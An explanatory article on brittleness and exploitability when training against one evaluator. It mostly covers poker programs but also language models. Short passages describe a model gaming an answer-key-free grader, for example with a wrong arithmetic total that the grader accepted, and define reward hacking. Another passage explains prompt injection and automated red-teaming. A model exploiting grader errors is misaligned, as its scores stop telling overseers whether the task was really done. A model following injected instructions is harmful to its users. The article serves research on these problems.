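# Training against one evaluator and failing against others: evidence from games and from AI alignment

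## Evaluators, best responses and exploitability

An *evaluator* is anything developers train an AI system against, such as an opponent in a game, a program that marks its answers, or a team of people who try to make it misbehave. A system can learn to do very well against the evaluator it trained with and still do badly against others. Researchers have studied this most closely in poker and Go, where they can measure the effect and sometimes compute it exactly. Language models now learn from evaluators too, but it is less clear how far the lessons from games apply to them.

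An evaluator that scores a model's output is a *grader*. Suppose one language model is learning to solve school arithmetic problems and a second grades it, judging whether the final answer is correct from the problem and the proposed solution, without an answer key. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) reproduces a solution from this kind of training. In the problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter, and the model had to find the total. It laid out its steps clearly and correctly got 8 for Peter and 28 for Quincy, but then added 5, 8 and 28 to make 31. The right total is 41, but the grader accepted the solution.

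Suppose training runs until this grader accepts everything the model writes, and a second grader that has the answer key then marks the same solutions. The first grader's scores can't be used to predict the second's, because the model would get perfect marks from the first whether it had learned arithmetic or had learned to write solutions this grader accepts. If the second grader's marks are much lower, the model is *brittle*, meaning that it is strong against the evaluator used in training and much weaker against others. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling used the word for poker strategies in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, and game theory has exact terms for what they meant.

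### Best response, equilibrium and exploitability

A *strategy* gives the probability of each action in every situation a player can face. Let u(s,t) be the average payoff to strategy s against strategy t. A *best response* to t is a strategy s that maximizes u(s,t). Schmid (2021) points out in *Search in Imperfect Information Games* that once one player's strategy is fixed, the other player faces an ordinary one-player problem, which standard learning methods can tackle. At least one best response is always deterministic, meaning that it picks a single action for each situation. A player who uses it is therefore easy to predict.

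Rock-paper-scissors can be scored as 1 point for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. Against an opponent who plays rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%, always playing paper gains an average of 0.50 points a round from beating rock and loses 0.25 to scissors, for a net average of 0.25. Always playing rock averages 0 and always playing scissors averages −0.25, so paper is the best response. But if the opponent switches to always playing scissors, the paper player loses 1 point every round.

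A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. With two players, each strategy is a best response to the other. In rock-paper-scissors the only equilibrium has both players choosing each move a third of the time, as *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) notes. The game is *zero-sum*, meaning one player's winnings are the other's losses. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every two-player zero-sum game has a *value*, a single number that a player can secure whatever the opponent does. The value of rock-paper-scissors is 0. In two-player poker one seat may have an advantage, so the value for a given seat need not be 0. But a player who follows an equilibrium strategy and takes both seats equally often cannot lose on average.

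*Exploitability* measures how far a strategy falls short of that guarantee against the opponent that is worst for it. With v for the value of the game,

ex(s) = max over opponents t of (v − u(s,t)).

The exploitability of s is v minus the lowest average payoff that any opponent t can hold s to. Always playing paper does worst against an opponent who always plays scissors, where its payoff is −1, so its exploitability is 0 − (−1) = 1. Uniform play has a payoff of 0 against every opponent, so its exploitability is 0. The rock-heavy opponent does worst against a player who always plays paper, where its average payoff is −0.25, so its exploitability is 0.25. Always playing paper is the best response to the rock-heavy opponent, but it is four times as exploitable.

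Uniform play wins nothing from the rock-heavy opponent, or even from one who always plays rock. More generally, Schmid notes that an equilibrium strategy may fail to take advantage of even a highly exploitable opponent. *Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria and Robust Best-Responses Using Sampling* (2014) describes the choice as a trade-off between exploitation, the most a player can win from a particular opponent, and exploitability, the most the player risks losing.

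A strategy between the two extremes can often keep most of the gain while avoiding most of the worst-case loss. For example, a player who mixes two-thirds paper with one-third rock earns about 0.17 a round against the rock-heavy opponent, two-thirds of what always playing paper would earn. The most the player can lose on average falls to 0.33 a round, a third of the earlier loss. Johanson and colleagues' *restricted Nash response* computes compromises of this sort in poker.

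All of this assumes that the player knows the opponent's strategy, but in practice it has to be estimated. *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (2023) gives a simple example in which a player watches 100 rounds, counts 25 rocks, 60 papers and 15 scissors, treats those shares as the opponent's probabilities, and favours scissors. If the estimate is right, always playing scissors earns 0.35 a round on average. But counting can miss patterns in the order of moves. An opponent who plays rock, paper and scissors in strict rotation produces equal counts and so looks like an equilibrium player, though anyone who spots the rotation can win every round. As a cautious default, the same paper recommends equilibrium play until the opponent shows a clear weakness.

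These definitions require two players with exactly opposed interests. Schmid explains that with more players, or with interests that partly coincide, different equilibria can have different values, and two players who each follow an equilibrium strategy can do badly together if they have chosen different equilibria. There is then no single v to put in the formula.

### The cross-table, held-out evaluators and fresh adversaries

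To see brittleness, researchers play every trained system against every evaluator and record the results in a *cross-table*, with one row per system and one column per evaluator. In the example below, each "heavy" opponent plays one move half the time and each of the other two a quarter of the time. The top three rows are the best responses to the three opponents, in the same order as the columns. The last column shows exploitability, which an ordinary cross-table does not include.

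| Strategy | Rock-heavy | Paper-heavy | Scissors-heavy | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always paper | +0.25 | 0 | −0.25 | 1 |
| Always scissors | −0.25 | +0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| Always rock | 0 | −0.25 | +0.25 | 1 |
| Two-thirds paper, one-third rock | +0.17 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.33 |
| Uniform | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the diagonal from the top left, each of the three best responses scores +0.25 against the opponent it was built for. Off the diagonal, the same strategies break even or lose, so they are brittle. How brittle a strategy looks depends heavily on which opponents the table includes. Someone who tested the always-paper player only on the paper-heavy opponent would see a score of 0 and might think the player harmless. The player's worst score in the table is −0.25, but it can lose a full point.

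That difference is why two kinds of test should be kept apart. A *held-out evaluator* is one that wasn't used in training, such as the scissors-heavy opponent for the always-paper player. Language-model developers can build one too. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a design in which researchers split their preference data in half, fit one grader to each half, train the model against one grader and use the other only for testing. A *fresh adversary* is an attacker that someone trains or adapts specifically against a finished system. For the always-paper player, that would be an opponent who watches a few rounds and starts playing scissors.

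A fresh adversary can look for whatever a particular player does wrong, so an evaluator that only reacts to the player by a fixed rule does not count as one. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a collection of test scenarios for systems that have to deal with other agents, has a rock-paper-scissors game in which some test opponents always play rock and others play the best response to the player's previous move. The second kind adapts, but its designers chose the rule in advance, and a player who works it out can play rock, expect paper in the next round, and beat it with scissors.

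Researchers freeze the system and train a fresh adversary against it, trying to find the t that attains the maximum in the formula for ex(s). If the adversary finds an exact best response, its winnings above its own equilibrium payoff equal the system's exploitability. A weaker adversary gives only a lower bound. A successful attack therefore proves that the system has a weakness, but an attack may fail only because the adversary was poor or ran out of time.

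The worst case is not always the right thing to measure, either. In Schmid's example, a strong chess program that loses to one particularly clever line of play has the same exploitability as a program that resigns every game, even though it is much better at chess. Results against a varied set of held-out evaluators are more informative for a system that will meet a known range of ordinary opponents, but a fresh adversary is the better test if people will have the time and motive to study the system.

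### How graders and attacks enter training

A language model learns from a grader in a loop. The model writes answers to a batch of prompts, the grader scores each answer, and a learning algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The updated model then writes new answers. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) uses a simple score, which is 1 if the grader accepts a short factual answer, 0 if it rejects it and 0.5 for "I don't know". A guess therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know" only if the grader would accept it more than half the time. Where no such check exists, developers often use a *reward model*, a grader trained on pairs of answers in which a person or another AI has marked the better one. It gives each answer a number r, and the training fits these numbers so that the probability that answer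 1 is preferred to answer 2 is 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). Two answers with equal scores get a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 points gives about 88%. Lambert describes a common safeguard, the *KL penalty*, which lowers the reward as the model's output drifts away from that of a frozen copy of the starting model. If the grader stays fixed throughout, the loop is a search for a best response to that grader, and the penalty keeps the model from fully reaching one.

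A *red team* is a group of people or models that try to make a system fail so that developers can measure the failure or train it away. In a common attack called prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a web page, file or message to get the model to follow them instead of the user's. Developers add successful attacks to the training data and reward the model for ignoring the hidden instructions, which is called *adversarial training*. They usually report progress as an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the system fails. Increasingly, the attackers are also models. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated red team, trained by reinforcement learning, for an agent that works inside a web browser. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) presents a model built to find weaknesses before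 wider deployment. According to the trade news site IT Brief UK, it sends a prompt, observes the response and tries again, while defender models train in parallel to resist the attacks and still complete their original tasks. If they didn't have to complete those tasks, they could resist every attack by refusing every request. Training against an opponent that learns at the same time is called *self-play*.

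### Three failures that look alike

A low score from a new evaluator can have at least three causes, and people often use the word "overfitting" for all of them.

The always-paper player shows *overfitting to one opponent*, because its strategy depends on habits that other opponents do not have. The scoring is still correct, since paper does beat rock and the player did earn its 0.25 a round. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) use the word in this sense in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, where they describe policies that overfit to the other agents' policies. The other opponents need not be unusual. For example, in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017) they differ only in the random seed, the arbitrary number that starts a training run.

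The total of 31 pictures is an example of *exploiting a grader's errors*, where the score itself is wrong. Lambert separates this from overfitting in the usual machine-learning sense, where a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones. A model that exploits its grader can keep scoring well on new problems because the grader makes the same mistakes there, so testing it on new problems with the same grader will not reveal the exploitation. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) counts outputs that the grader accepts even though they are wrong according to the reference answers, and measures how much this count has risen since the start of training. Measuring the rise makes sense because every grader makes some mistakes before any model has learned to seek them out. *Reward hacking* is the broader term for raising a grader's score without doing the task better.

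*Meeting unfamiliar inputs* means reaching a situation that the system's training never covered, where its behavior is more or less arbitrary. This can happen even when the opponent has not changed and the grader is not faulty. Lanctot and colleagues point out that even a system trained against equilibrium opponents may fail in parts of a game that no equilibrium strategy reaches. Rock-paper-scissors is too small to show this, since every round presents the same situation. In Go or in conversation, most possible situations never come up in training, and a new adversary may win just by steering the system into one of them.

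A single entry in a cross-table does not show which of these causes is responsible. If a language model scores well with its first grader and badly with a second, it may have exploited the first grader's mistakes, the second grader may have different preferences, or the second test may have used a new kind of prompt. Researchers can separate these causes by changing one thing at a time. Having both graders score the same answers, and checking the scores against a reliable answer key, shows whether the first grader was wrong. Having the system play a new opponent from familiar positions isolates its dependence on the old opponent. Testing it on unusual inputs with no attacker involved shows how it handles unfamiliarity alone.

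## Poker programs built to beat one opponent

Johanson and colleagues called best responses brittle in 2007, based on matches between computer programs playing two-player limit Texas hold'em. Each player holds two private cards, five shared cards appear during the hand, and players fold, call or raise by a fixed amount in four rounds of betting. Researchers measure winnings in mb/h, thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two compulsory opening bets) per hand. A player who folds every hand loses 750 mb/h. Luck matters so much that a player who is 10 mb/h better than another needs over a million hands to be 95% certain of coming out ahead.

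### Replying to a model of the opponent

The full game has about 9.17 × 10¹⁷ states, too many to compute an exact best response in 2007. Johanson and colleagues therefore worked in an *abstraction*, a smaller game that treats similar hands as identical and has about 6.45 × 10⁹ states. They could not translate an opposing program's strategy directly into this smaller game, because the program might use a different abstraction. Their method, *frequentist best response*, instead models the opponent from its play.

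The opponent first plays about five million hands against a trivial program that calls and raises with equal probability. This produces a wide range of betting sequences, many of which would rarely occur if the opponent played against itself. For each of the opponent's decisions, the researchers find the matching situation in the abstraction and add one to the count for the action it took. The model chooses actions in proportion to these counts, so if the opponent raised on 30 of 100 visits to a situation, the model raises there 30% of the time. In situations the opponent never reached, the model always calls. The researchers then compute the best response to the model within the abstraction.

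Johanson and colleagues built replies to seven programs and played each reply against all seven and against CFR5, an approximate equilibrium strategy from the same abstraction. The table below shows part of the results, in mb/h won by the program in the row. The averages cover all eight opponents.

| | A60 | A80 | S1239 | S1399 | CFR5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to A60 | 2170 | −701 | −359 | −305 | −620 | −142 |
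| Best response to A80 | −557 | 1048 | −251 | −231 | −331 | −148 |
| Best response to S1239 | −89 | −42 | 106 | 91 | −87 | 3 |
| Best response to S1399 | −48 | −77 | 75 | 118 | −109 | −11 |
| CFR5 | 93 | 41 | 70 | 68 | 0 | 56 |

A60 and A80 were failed attempts to build programs that exploit other programs. The reply to A60 wins 2,170 mb/h from it, nearly three times what A60 would lose by folding every hand. The same reply loses 701 mb/h to A80, almost as much as it would lose by folding every hand, and 620 mb/h to CFR5. Although A60 is weak, and CFR5 beats it by 93 mb/h without any information about it, all six replies to other programs lose to A60. In the full table, the replies lose 42 of their 49 matchups against opponents they were not built to beat.

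The same equilibrium-finding algorithm produced S1239 and S1399 in the same abstraction, and they differ only in how many iterations it ran. The reply to S1239 wins 106 mb/h from S1239, while the reply to S1399 wins only 75 mb/h from S1239. These replies still win against the other program, but even this small change of opponent reduces the winnings by about 30%.

Some of the damage may come from situations that the original opponent never reached. The program's play in those situations was optimized against a player who always calls, but a different opponent may reach them and do something other than call.

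### Restricted Nash response

Johanson and colleagues wanted a program that could profit from a model of its opponent without relying on it completely. They imagine a designer who has a model of an old version of a program and expects the new version to play 75% of hands the same way and the other 25% in any way at all. Their method represents this belief as a modified game. Before each hand, chance decides whether the opponent must follow the model for the whole hand, which happens with probability p, or may play freely. Only the opponent knows which case applies. The player's strategy in an equilibrium of this game is called a *restricted Nash response*.

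With p = 0 this is ordinary equilibrium play, and with p = 1 it is a best response to the model. For values in between, the free opponent adapts to the player's attempt to exploit the model. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (Milec, Kovařík and Lisý, 2025) points out that this makes the problem harder than finding a best response to a mixture of the model and an ordinary equilibrium strategy.

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the model is the earlier rock-heavy opponent and p = 0.8. The model then accounts for 40% rock, 20% paper and 20% scissors, and the free opponent chooses how to use the remaining 20%. In equilibrium it plays scissors two-thirds of that time and paper one-third, so the totals are 40% rock, 26.7% paper and 33.3% scissors. Rock and paper then each earn the player 1/15 a round and scissors loses 2/15, so the player uses only rock and paper. The player mixes one-third rock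 with two-thirds paper, because the free opponent then does equally well with paper and scissors and gains nothing by changing. This is the compromise from the earlier table, which wins 1/6 a round from the rock-heavy opponent and can lose at most 1/3.

A simpler compromise is to blend two finished strategies, playing the best response in some rounds and uniformly at random in the rest. To win the same 1/6 a round, the blend has to use always-paper in two-thirds of rounds. It then loses 2/3 a round to an opponent who always plays scissors, which is twice the risk. The blend plays rock, the move that beats scissors, only a ninth of the time, and it plays scissors, the worst move against a rock-heavy opponent, just as often.

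In such a small game, the restricted response changes in jumps as p rises. It is uniform play when p is below 2/3, the mixture described above when p is between 2/3 and 8/9, and always paper when p is above 8/9. Poker has many more intermediate strategies. When Johanson and colleagues varied p against PsOpti4 and A80, they found that giving up a small amount of winnings could reduce exploitability by a very large amount.

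### Why no equally safe strategy does better

Johanson and colleagues proved that, for any p above 0, a restricted Nash response wins at least as much from the model as any strategy that is equally safe or safer in the worst case. An earlier method by McCracken and Bowling searched for such strategies directly, but it was too slow even for games of moderate size.

The proof is short. Let m be the model, f the free opponent's strategy and s the restricted response, and let ε be the exploitability of s. Nothing the free opponent does affects the hands that follow the model, so f simply does as much damage to s as possible, and u(s,f) = v − ε. In the modified game s therefore earns

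p·u(s,m) + (1 − p)(v − ε).

Now take any rival strategy s′ whose exploitability is at most ε. It earns at least v − ε against every opponent, including f, so in the modified game it earns at least

p·u(s′,m) + (1 − p)(v − ε).

But s is a best response to the opponent's combined play, so s′ can't earn more than s against it. The second terms are equal and cancel, leaving u(s,m) ≥ u(s′,m).

Similar reasoning limits how much the player risks. An equilibrium strategy would earn at least v in the modified game, so s must too. Rearranging that inequality shows that ε is at most p/(1 − p) times the gain, meaning the amount above v that s wins from the model. *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (Milec, Kubíček and Lisý, 2021) states this bound and extends it to programs that look only a few moves ahead. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the bound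 is 4 × 1/6 = 2/3, twice the true loss. It was even looser in the paper's poker experiments. At p = 0.5 the bound equals the gain, but the measured exploitability was rarely as much as a tenth of that.

The theorem guarantees the most profit for a given level of risk only against the model, not against a real opponent who differs from it.

### What the compromise achieved in poker

For the second cross-table, Johanson and colleagues chose p separately for each of the seven opponents so that each response's exploitability, computed inside the abstraction, was about 100 mb/h. In the full game, an opponent who can tell apart hands that the abstraction merges may win more than that.

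| | A60 | A80 | S1239 | S1399 | CFR5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted response to A60 | 582 | −22 | 37 | 39 | −45 | 78 |
| Restricted response to A80 | 22 | 293 | 11 | 12 | −29 | 46 |
| Restricted response to S1239 | 68 | 31 | 111 | 106 | −20 | 59 |
| Restricted response to S1399 | 66 | 29 | 105 | 112 | −24 | 58 |
| CFR5 | 93 | 41 | 70 | 68 | 0 | 56 |

The worst result in the full table is now −45, compared with −701 before, and the responses lose in only 12 of the 49 pairings with opponents they were not built for. In return, the response to A60 gives up almost three-quarters of its winnings from A60, though it still wins six times as much as CFR5 does. The response to S1399 now wins 105 from the nearly identical S1239, only 6 less than the response built for S1239. Johanson and colleagues conclude that the method has to concentrate on weaknesses the two programs share.

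Three of the seven restricted responses average less than CFR5's 56 mb/h, and three more beat it by 3 mb/h or less. Only the response to A60 is clearly ahead, because it wins 582 mb/h from A60. If each response's intended opponent is left out, all seven average less than CFR5 does against the same remaining programs. The gaps are only 2 to 4 mb/h for the responses to the three S programs, but the response to A60 falls to about 7 mb/h, against 51 for CFR5. On these figures, a restricted response is worth having when the designer has a fairly good idea of who the opponent will be, but equilibrium play does at least as well against an unknown opponent.

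A program may do better if it can choose among several responses. Johanson and colleagues built two adaptive programs, each of which used a standard algorithm to choose among four responses according to how well each was doing in the match. One had restricted responses to PsOpti4, A80, S1399 and S2298, and the other had frequentist best responses to the same programs. Both played 1,000-hand matches against those four programs and two held-out ones, Bluffbot and Monash, which had finished second and third in an event at the 2006 AAAI Computer Poker Competition. The program with restricted responses won more from the held-out pair than a near-equilibrium program did. The program with best responses did poorly against them, and its good average against the four familiar opponents came entirely from beating A80. Two held-out programs are a small sample, and this test doesn't separate the value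 of safer responses from the value of having four to choose from.

### When the data are scarce

Observations of real opponents are often limited, and restricted responses can then perform badly. Johanson and Bowling (2009) tested this in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* on Orange, a slightly too aggressive program that can lose at most 28 mb/h within the abstraction. With a model based on a million hands, raising p kept increasing the winnings against the model but eventually reduced them against Orange itself, because the response had fitted errors in the model. With fewer than 100,000 hands, raising p made the response easier to exploit and less profitable.

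The source of the hands also mattered. A million hands of Orange playing itself were useless for building a restricted response, even though they show how Orange normally plays, because they never reached large parts of the game. In those parts, the model defaulted to always calling.

Johanson and Bowling's answer, the *data-biased response*, replaces the single p with a separate probability for each situation. One version uses

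P(I) = P_max · n/(s + n),

where n is the number of times the opponent has acted in situation I, P_max is the highest confidence the designer allows, and s controls how quickly confidence grows. With s = 1 and P_max = 1, a single observation gives a probability of one half and nine observations give 90%. With no observations the probability is zero. The method then assumes a free, worst-case opponent in that situation, and it no longer needs an invented default such as always calling.

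This version did not overfit to the model of Orange even with P_max = 1. A cruder rule, which gave full confidence after a single observation, still overfit, so the default calls were not the only problem. Small samples also caused errors in the action frequencies. A similar rule, in which confidence rose linearly over the first ten observations, gained almost nothing over equilibrium play from 100 or 1,000 hands, but it added little risk as long as P_max was below 1. It could also use the self-play hands, though it gained less from them than from hands against the trivial program.

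In these experiments the observer saw both players' cards after every hand. In an ordinary game, an opponent who folds doesn't show their cards. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) points out that the observer then may not know which situation the opponent was in, and so can't simply keep a counter for each situation.

### Recent agents

Later researchers applied these methods to much larger games. Milec, Kubíček and Lisý computed an approximate best response during play to SlumBot, a public program for no-limit hold'em, in which players choose how much to bet. This response won 1,774 mb/h. They had access to SlumBot's strategy, and they call best responses impractical for real play because a player never has an exact model of the opponent. Their look-ahead also assumed perfect play beyond the last move it examined, so it could miss an opponent's later mistakes.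 Milec, Kovařík and Lisý removed that assumption in 2025. In Leduc hold'em, a six-card game with two betting rounds, this raised winnings per hand from 1 to 2.3 against one of four hand-written opponents and from 1 to 4.2 against another. Against 1,000 random opponents, winnings rose only from 2.48 to 2.54.

Other recent agents learn to recognize an opponent as they play. For *StratFormer*, Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026) trained a neural network on 50 artificial Leduc opponents, teaching it to predict each one's actions and to move further from equilibrium play against weaker ones. Against 12 held-out opponents, it won an average of 0.106 big blinds a hand more than an equilibrium program playing the same deals. About two-thirds of the gain came from a single opponent that raises wildly, and the average without that opponent is about 0.04. StratFormer did worse than equilibrium play against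 four of the milder opponents, although two of those differences could be noise. Its largest shortfall was 0.171, against a player who calls slightly too often, and Caen and colleagues suggest that it bluffed too much against someone who rarely folds. It also did 0.050 worse than the equilibrium program when the opponent was the equilibrium program itself.

*AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) reports stronger results against unseen opponents. Its agent reads a record of earlier hands against the same opponent. It trained against good and older versions of itself and against a set of hand-written weak players. In Leduc it won 1.10 big blinds a hand from the eight weak players it had trained against and 1.16 from twelve new ones, compared with 0.41 and 0.53 for equilibrium play. Hiding the earlier hands from the trained agent cut its winnings by about half, so much of its advantage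 comes from adapting to the opponent.

The agent took a smaller share of the available winnings from new opponents than from familiar ones. It won slightly more from the new ones, 1.16 compared with 1.10, but they were easier to exploit. Murgoci and colleagues computed the most that any strategy could win from each player, which averages about 1.5 for the familiar group and 1.9 for the new one. The agent therefore took roughly 72% of what was available from familiar players and 60% from new ones. In Kuhn poker, a three-card game, its winnings fell from 0.38 to 0.10, or from about 94% of what was available to about half. That is still more than equilibrium play wins from the same players, but the new players in both games were mostly variations on the familiar players' styles.

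AlphaExploitem nearly broke even against an equilibrium program in Leduc, but that is weak evidence of how it would do against a worst-case opponent, since equilibrium play can fail to profit from even large weaknesses.

*SafeAdapt-Poker* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also measured the worst case. It compared older and newer methods in Leduc against the same held-out opponents, some weak and some strong. The first three columns below show winnings relative to a fixed near-equilibrium program.

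| | Weak opponents | Strong opponents | Worst opponent | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-equilibrium program | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.016 |
| Best response | +0.110 | −0.083 | −0.185 | 0.156 |
| Restricted Nash response | +0.041 | −0.016 | −0.042 | 0.058 |
| Data-biased response | +0.049 | −0.021 | −0.054 | 0.064 |
| StratFormer | +0.066 | −0.019 | −0.045 | 0.052 |
| SafeAdapt | +0.072 | −0.005 | −0.013 | 0.026 |

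Every method that departs from equilibrium play loses something against strong opponents, and the best response loses by far the most. SafeAdapt, Hu and colleagues' program, loses the least. It has a limited budget for departing from the near-equilibrium program over a whole session, measured in KL divergence, the same quantity that the KL penalty limits in language-model training. Before using any of the budget, SafeAdapt estimates how much a departure could lose and whether the budget would gain more if used later. If the opponent's recent play no longer resembles its earlier play, SafeAdapt returns to the near-equilibrium program. SafeAdapt showed the same pattern in a simplified no-limit hold'em, where it gained 42.7 mb/h overall and lost 4.8 against strong opponents.

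A stricter safeguard is to test each new strategy before playing it. The program in Li and Huang (2026), *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, builds a response from the deviations it has confirmed in the opponent's play. It then computes the most any opponent could win against that response (its exploitability) and plays the response only if this is within a set limit. With a limit of 0.15 chips a hand in Leduc, the program gained 0.209 on average against 24 opponents. A blend of best response and equilibrium play, using the same kind of opponent model, gained slightly more, 0.227, but at one point it played a strategy with an exploitability of 2.04.

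Li and Huang also tried an opponent that plays badly at first and then switches to the best response to the strategy the program has adopted by then. Against it, a version of the program with no budget lost 1.25 chips a hand, and the version with the budget lost 0.009. But the version with the budget is so cautious that it often finds nothing it can safely exploit. It played 12 opponents whose errors were small and spread over many decisions. After 800 hands, it had moved away from equilibrium play against only one of them, and after 5,000 hands, against seven. The test needs an exact best response to every candidate strategy, which takes about three milliseconds in Leduc because the whole game is small enough to search.

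## Measuring the worst case in poker

A cross-table shows how a program does only against the opponents included in it. Finding the most that any opponent could win against the program requires computing a best response in the full game, which researchers thought for years was infeasible even for limit hold'em. The usual method examines every state of the game once, which would take about ten years at three billion states a second. In *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (2011), Johanson, Waugh and colleagues reduced the time to about a day on 72 processors.

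### The exact calculation

The calculation works backwards from the end of a hand. The tested program's fixed strategy determines how likely it is to reach any point with each possible pair of private cards. Suppose it bets on the last round, and its probability of reaching this point and betting was 0.3 with cards that beat the responder's and 0.1 with worse ones. Calling costs 1 chip and would win the 5 chips in the pot. The weighted value of calling is 0.1 × 5 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.2, and folding is worth 0, so the best response is to call.

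The calculation makes this choice for every pair of cards the responder could hold and passes the better value back to the previous decision. Where the tested program acts or the dealer turns over a card, it adds up the values of the branches. It works back to the start of the hand, does the same for the other seat, and averages the two results to get the program's exploitability. This doesn't require knowing the value of the game, because one seat's advantage is the other's disadvantage and the two cancel in the average.

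Most of the savings come from avoiding repeated work. Johanson and colleagues follow each hand as a spectator would, seeing only the bets and shared cards. A player can hold up to 1,326 different pairs, but the tested program's choices cannot depend on which one the responder has. The calculation can therefore look up the program's probabilities once and use them for all the responder's pairs, which the researchers estimate made it about 110 times faster. When the players show their cards, only the ranking of the hands matters, so one pass through a sorted list replaces comparing every pair with every other, making that step 7.7 times faster. Treating interchangeable suits as identical made the game tree 21.5 times smaller. The remaining calculation splits into 24,570 independent pieces that take about four and a half minutes each.

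The table shows the result for seven programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition, in mb/h. Rockhopper was the top-ranked entry.

| Program | Result against Rockhopper | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean.IRO | −3 | 135 |
| Hyperborean.TBR | −1 | 141 |
| GGValuta | −7 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | – | 300 |
| GS6.IRO | −37 | 318 |
| PULPO | −9 | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 | 422 |

Four programs lost less than 10 mb/h to Rockhopper, and their exploitability ranges from 135 to 399 mb/h. Rockhopper is more than twice as exploitable as either of the two Hyperborean programs. For comparison, a program that always calls has an exploitability of 1,163 mb/h, and professional players aim to win at least 50 mb/h.

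PULPO won the competition's other event, which ranked programs by their total winnings against all the entrants. Most of its rivals tried to approximate an equilibrium, but PULPO picks a single action in each situation. This makes it easier to exploit but earns more from weak opponents, and it worked well against ordinary competitors. The best response in the table is calculated from the program's complete strategy, and Johanson and colleagues think an opponent without access to that strategy would be unlikely to win even 135 mb/h from Hyperborean.

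### The simplified game as an evaluator

The competition's equilibrium programs trained in abstractions, the smaller games that treat similar hands as identical. One common method ranks the possible cards at each deal by a measure of hand strength and divides them into groups of equal size. The program must play every hand in a group the same way. If a group contains one hand that should call and another that should fold, the program plays a compromise that is wrong for both. Its opponent in training sees its own cards just as coarsely, so it cannot exploit the mistake as fully as a real opponent can.

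An abstraction is therefore an evaluator in the same sense as a fixed opponent or a grader. Training reduces the program's losses against the best opponent inside the abstraction, and developers hope that its losses in the full game will fall too. Johanson and colleagues used the exact calculation to check this, tracking programs in two abstractions of equal size over as many as eight billion iterations of a standard equilibrium-finding algorithm. Exploitability kept falling inside the abstraction, but in the full game it fell quickly at first and then rose slowly and steadily for the rest of the run. The researchers call this a form of overfitting, and the training results alone would not have revealed it.

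In one abstraction, ordinary training produced a strategy with a full-game exploitability of 267 mb/h. Overstating the winner's payoff by 4% during training reduced this to 261 mb/h. The researchers suggest that the distortion may mask some of the errors the abstraction causes. The gain is only about 2%, but it shows that an abstraction's equilibrium need not be the strategy within it that is least exploitable in the full game.

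Refining an abstraction by splitting its groups into smaller ones can make the resulting strategy much more exploitable. Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues (2009) found cases of this in a toy poker game, in *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games*. Whether it can happen depends on the opponent's view. *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) states a theorem that refining a player's view never makes that player's equilibrium strategy more exploitable when only that player's view is simplified. The theorem fails if the opponent's view is simplified as well. A player who sees more detail can then exploit the opponent's missing information, and that may be the wrong thing to learn for the full game.

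In limit hold'em, finer abstractions mostly helped. Johanson and colleagues tried four ways of grouping hands, and larger abstractions gave less exploitable strategies with all four, though the gains shrank as the abstractions grew. The University of Alberta's competition programs also became steadily less exploitable between 2007 and 2010. The toy examples show that a finer abstraction isn't guaranteed to help, so developers still had to measure how exploitable their strategies were. *Finding Optimal Abstract Strategies in Extensive-Form Games* (Johanson, Bard and colleagues, 2012) reported the least exploitable limit hold'em strategy known at the time.

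### Local best response

The program Cepheus essentially solved limit hold'em in 2015 after more than 900 processor-years of computation, according to Lisý and Bowling's *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (2016). Lecture slides from Swarthmore College define "essentially solved" as an exploitability below 1 mb/h. The competition version of no-limit hold'em has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, compared with about 10¹⁴ in the limit game, and nobody can compute an exact best response in it.

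Lisý and Bowling's substitute, *local best response*, plays ordinary hands against the tested program and chooses its moves as it goes. Unlike a normal opponent, it needs access to the probability that the program would take each action with any given cards.

At the start of a hand, it treats every pair of cards the program could hold as equally likely. Each time the program acts, it multiplies the probability of each pair by the chance that the program would act that way with those cards, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If the program raises 80% of the time with one pair and 20% with another, a raise makes the first pair four times as likely as the second.

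To choose its own move, local best response looks one action ahead. It assumes that after this action nobody will bet again and that the program will either fold at once or stay in to the end. Let P be the pot, C the cost of calling, and W the chance of winning against the pairs the program may hold. Calling is then worth

W·P − (1 − W)·C.

For a bet of b chips, let F be the chance that the program folds and W′ the chance of winning against the pairs that would not fold. The bet is worth

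F·P + (1 − F)·[W′·(P + b) − (1 − W′)·(C + b)].

Local best response takes the action worth the most, or folds if none is worth more than zero. Suppose the pot is 100 chips, there is nothing to call, and its hand wins 20% of the time. Checking is worth 20 chips. If a bet of 100 would make the program fold 60% of the time, and the hand would win 5% of the time when the program doesn't fold, the bet is worth 60 + 0.4 × (0.05 × 200 − 0.95 × 100) = 26 chips, so local best response bluffs.

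All of these are legal moves by a player who cannot see the opponent's cards, so the player's average winnings are a lower bound on the opponent's exploitability.

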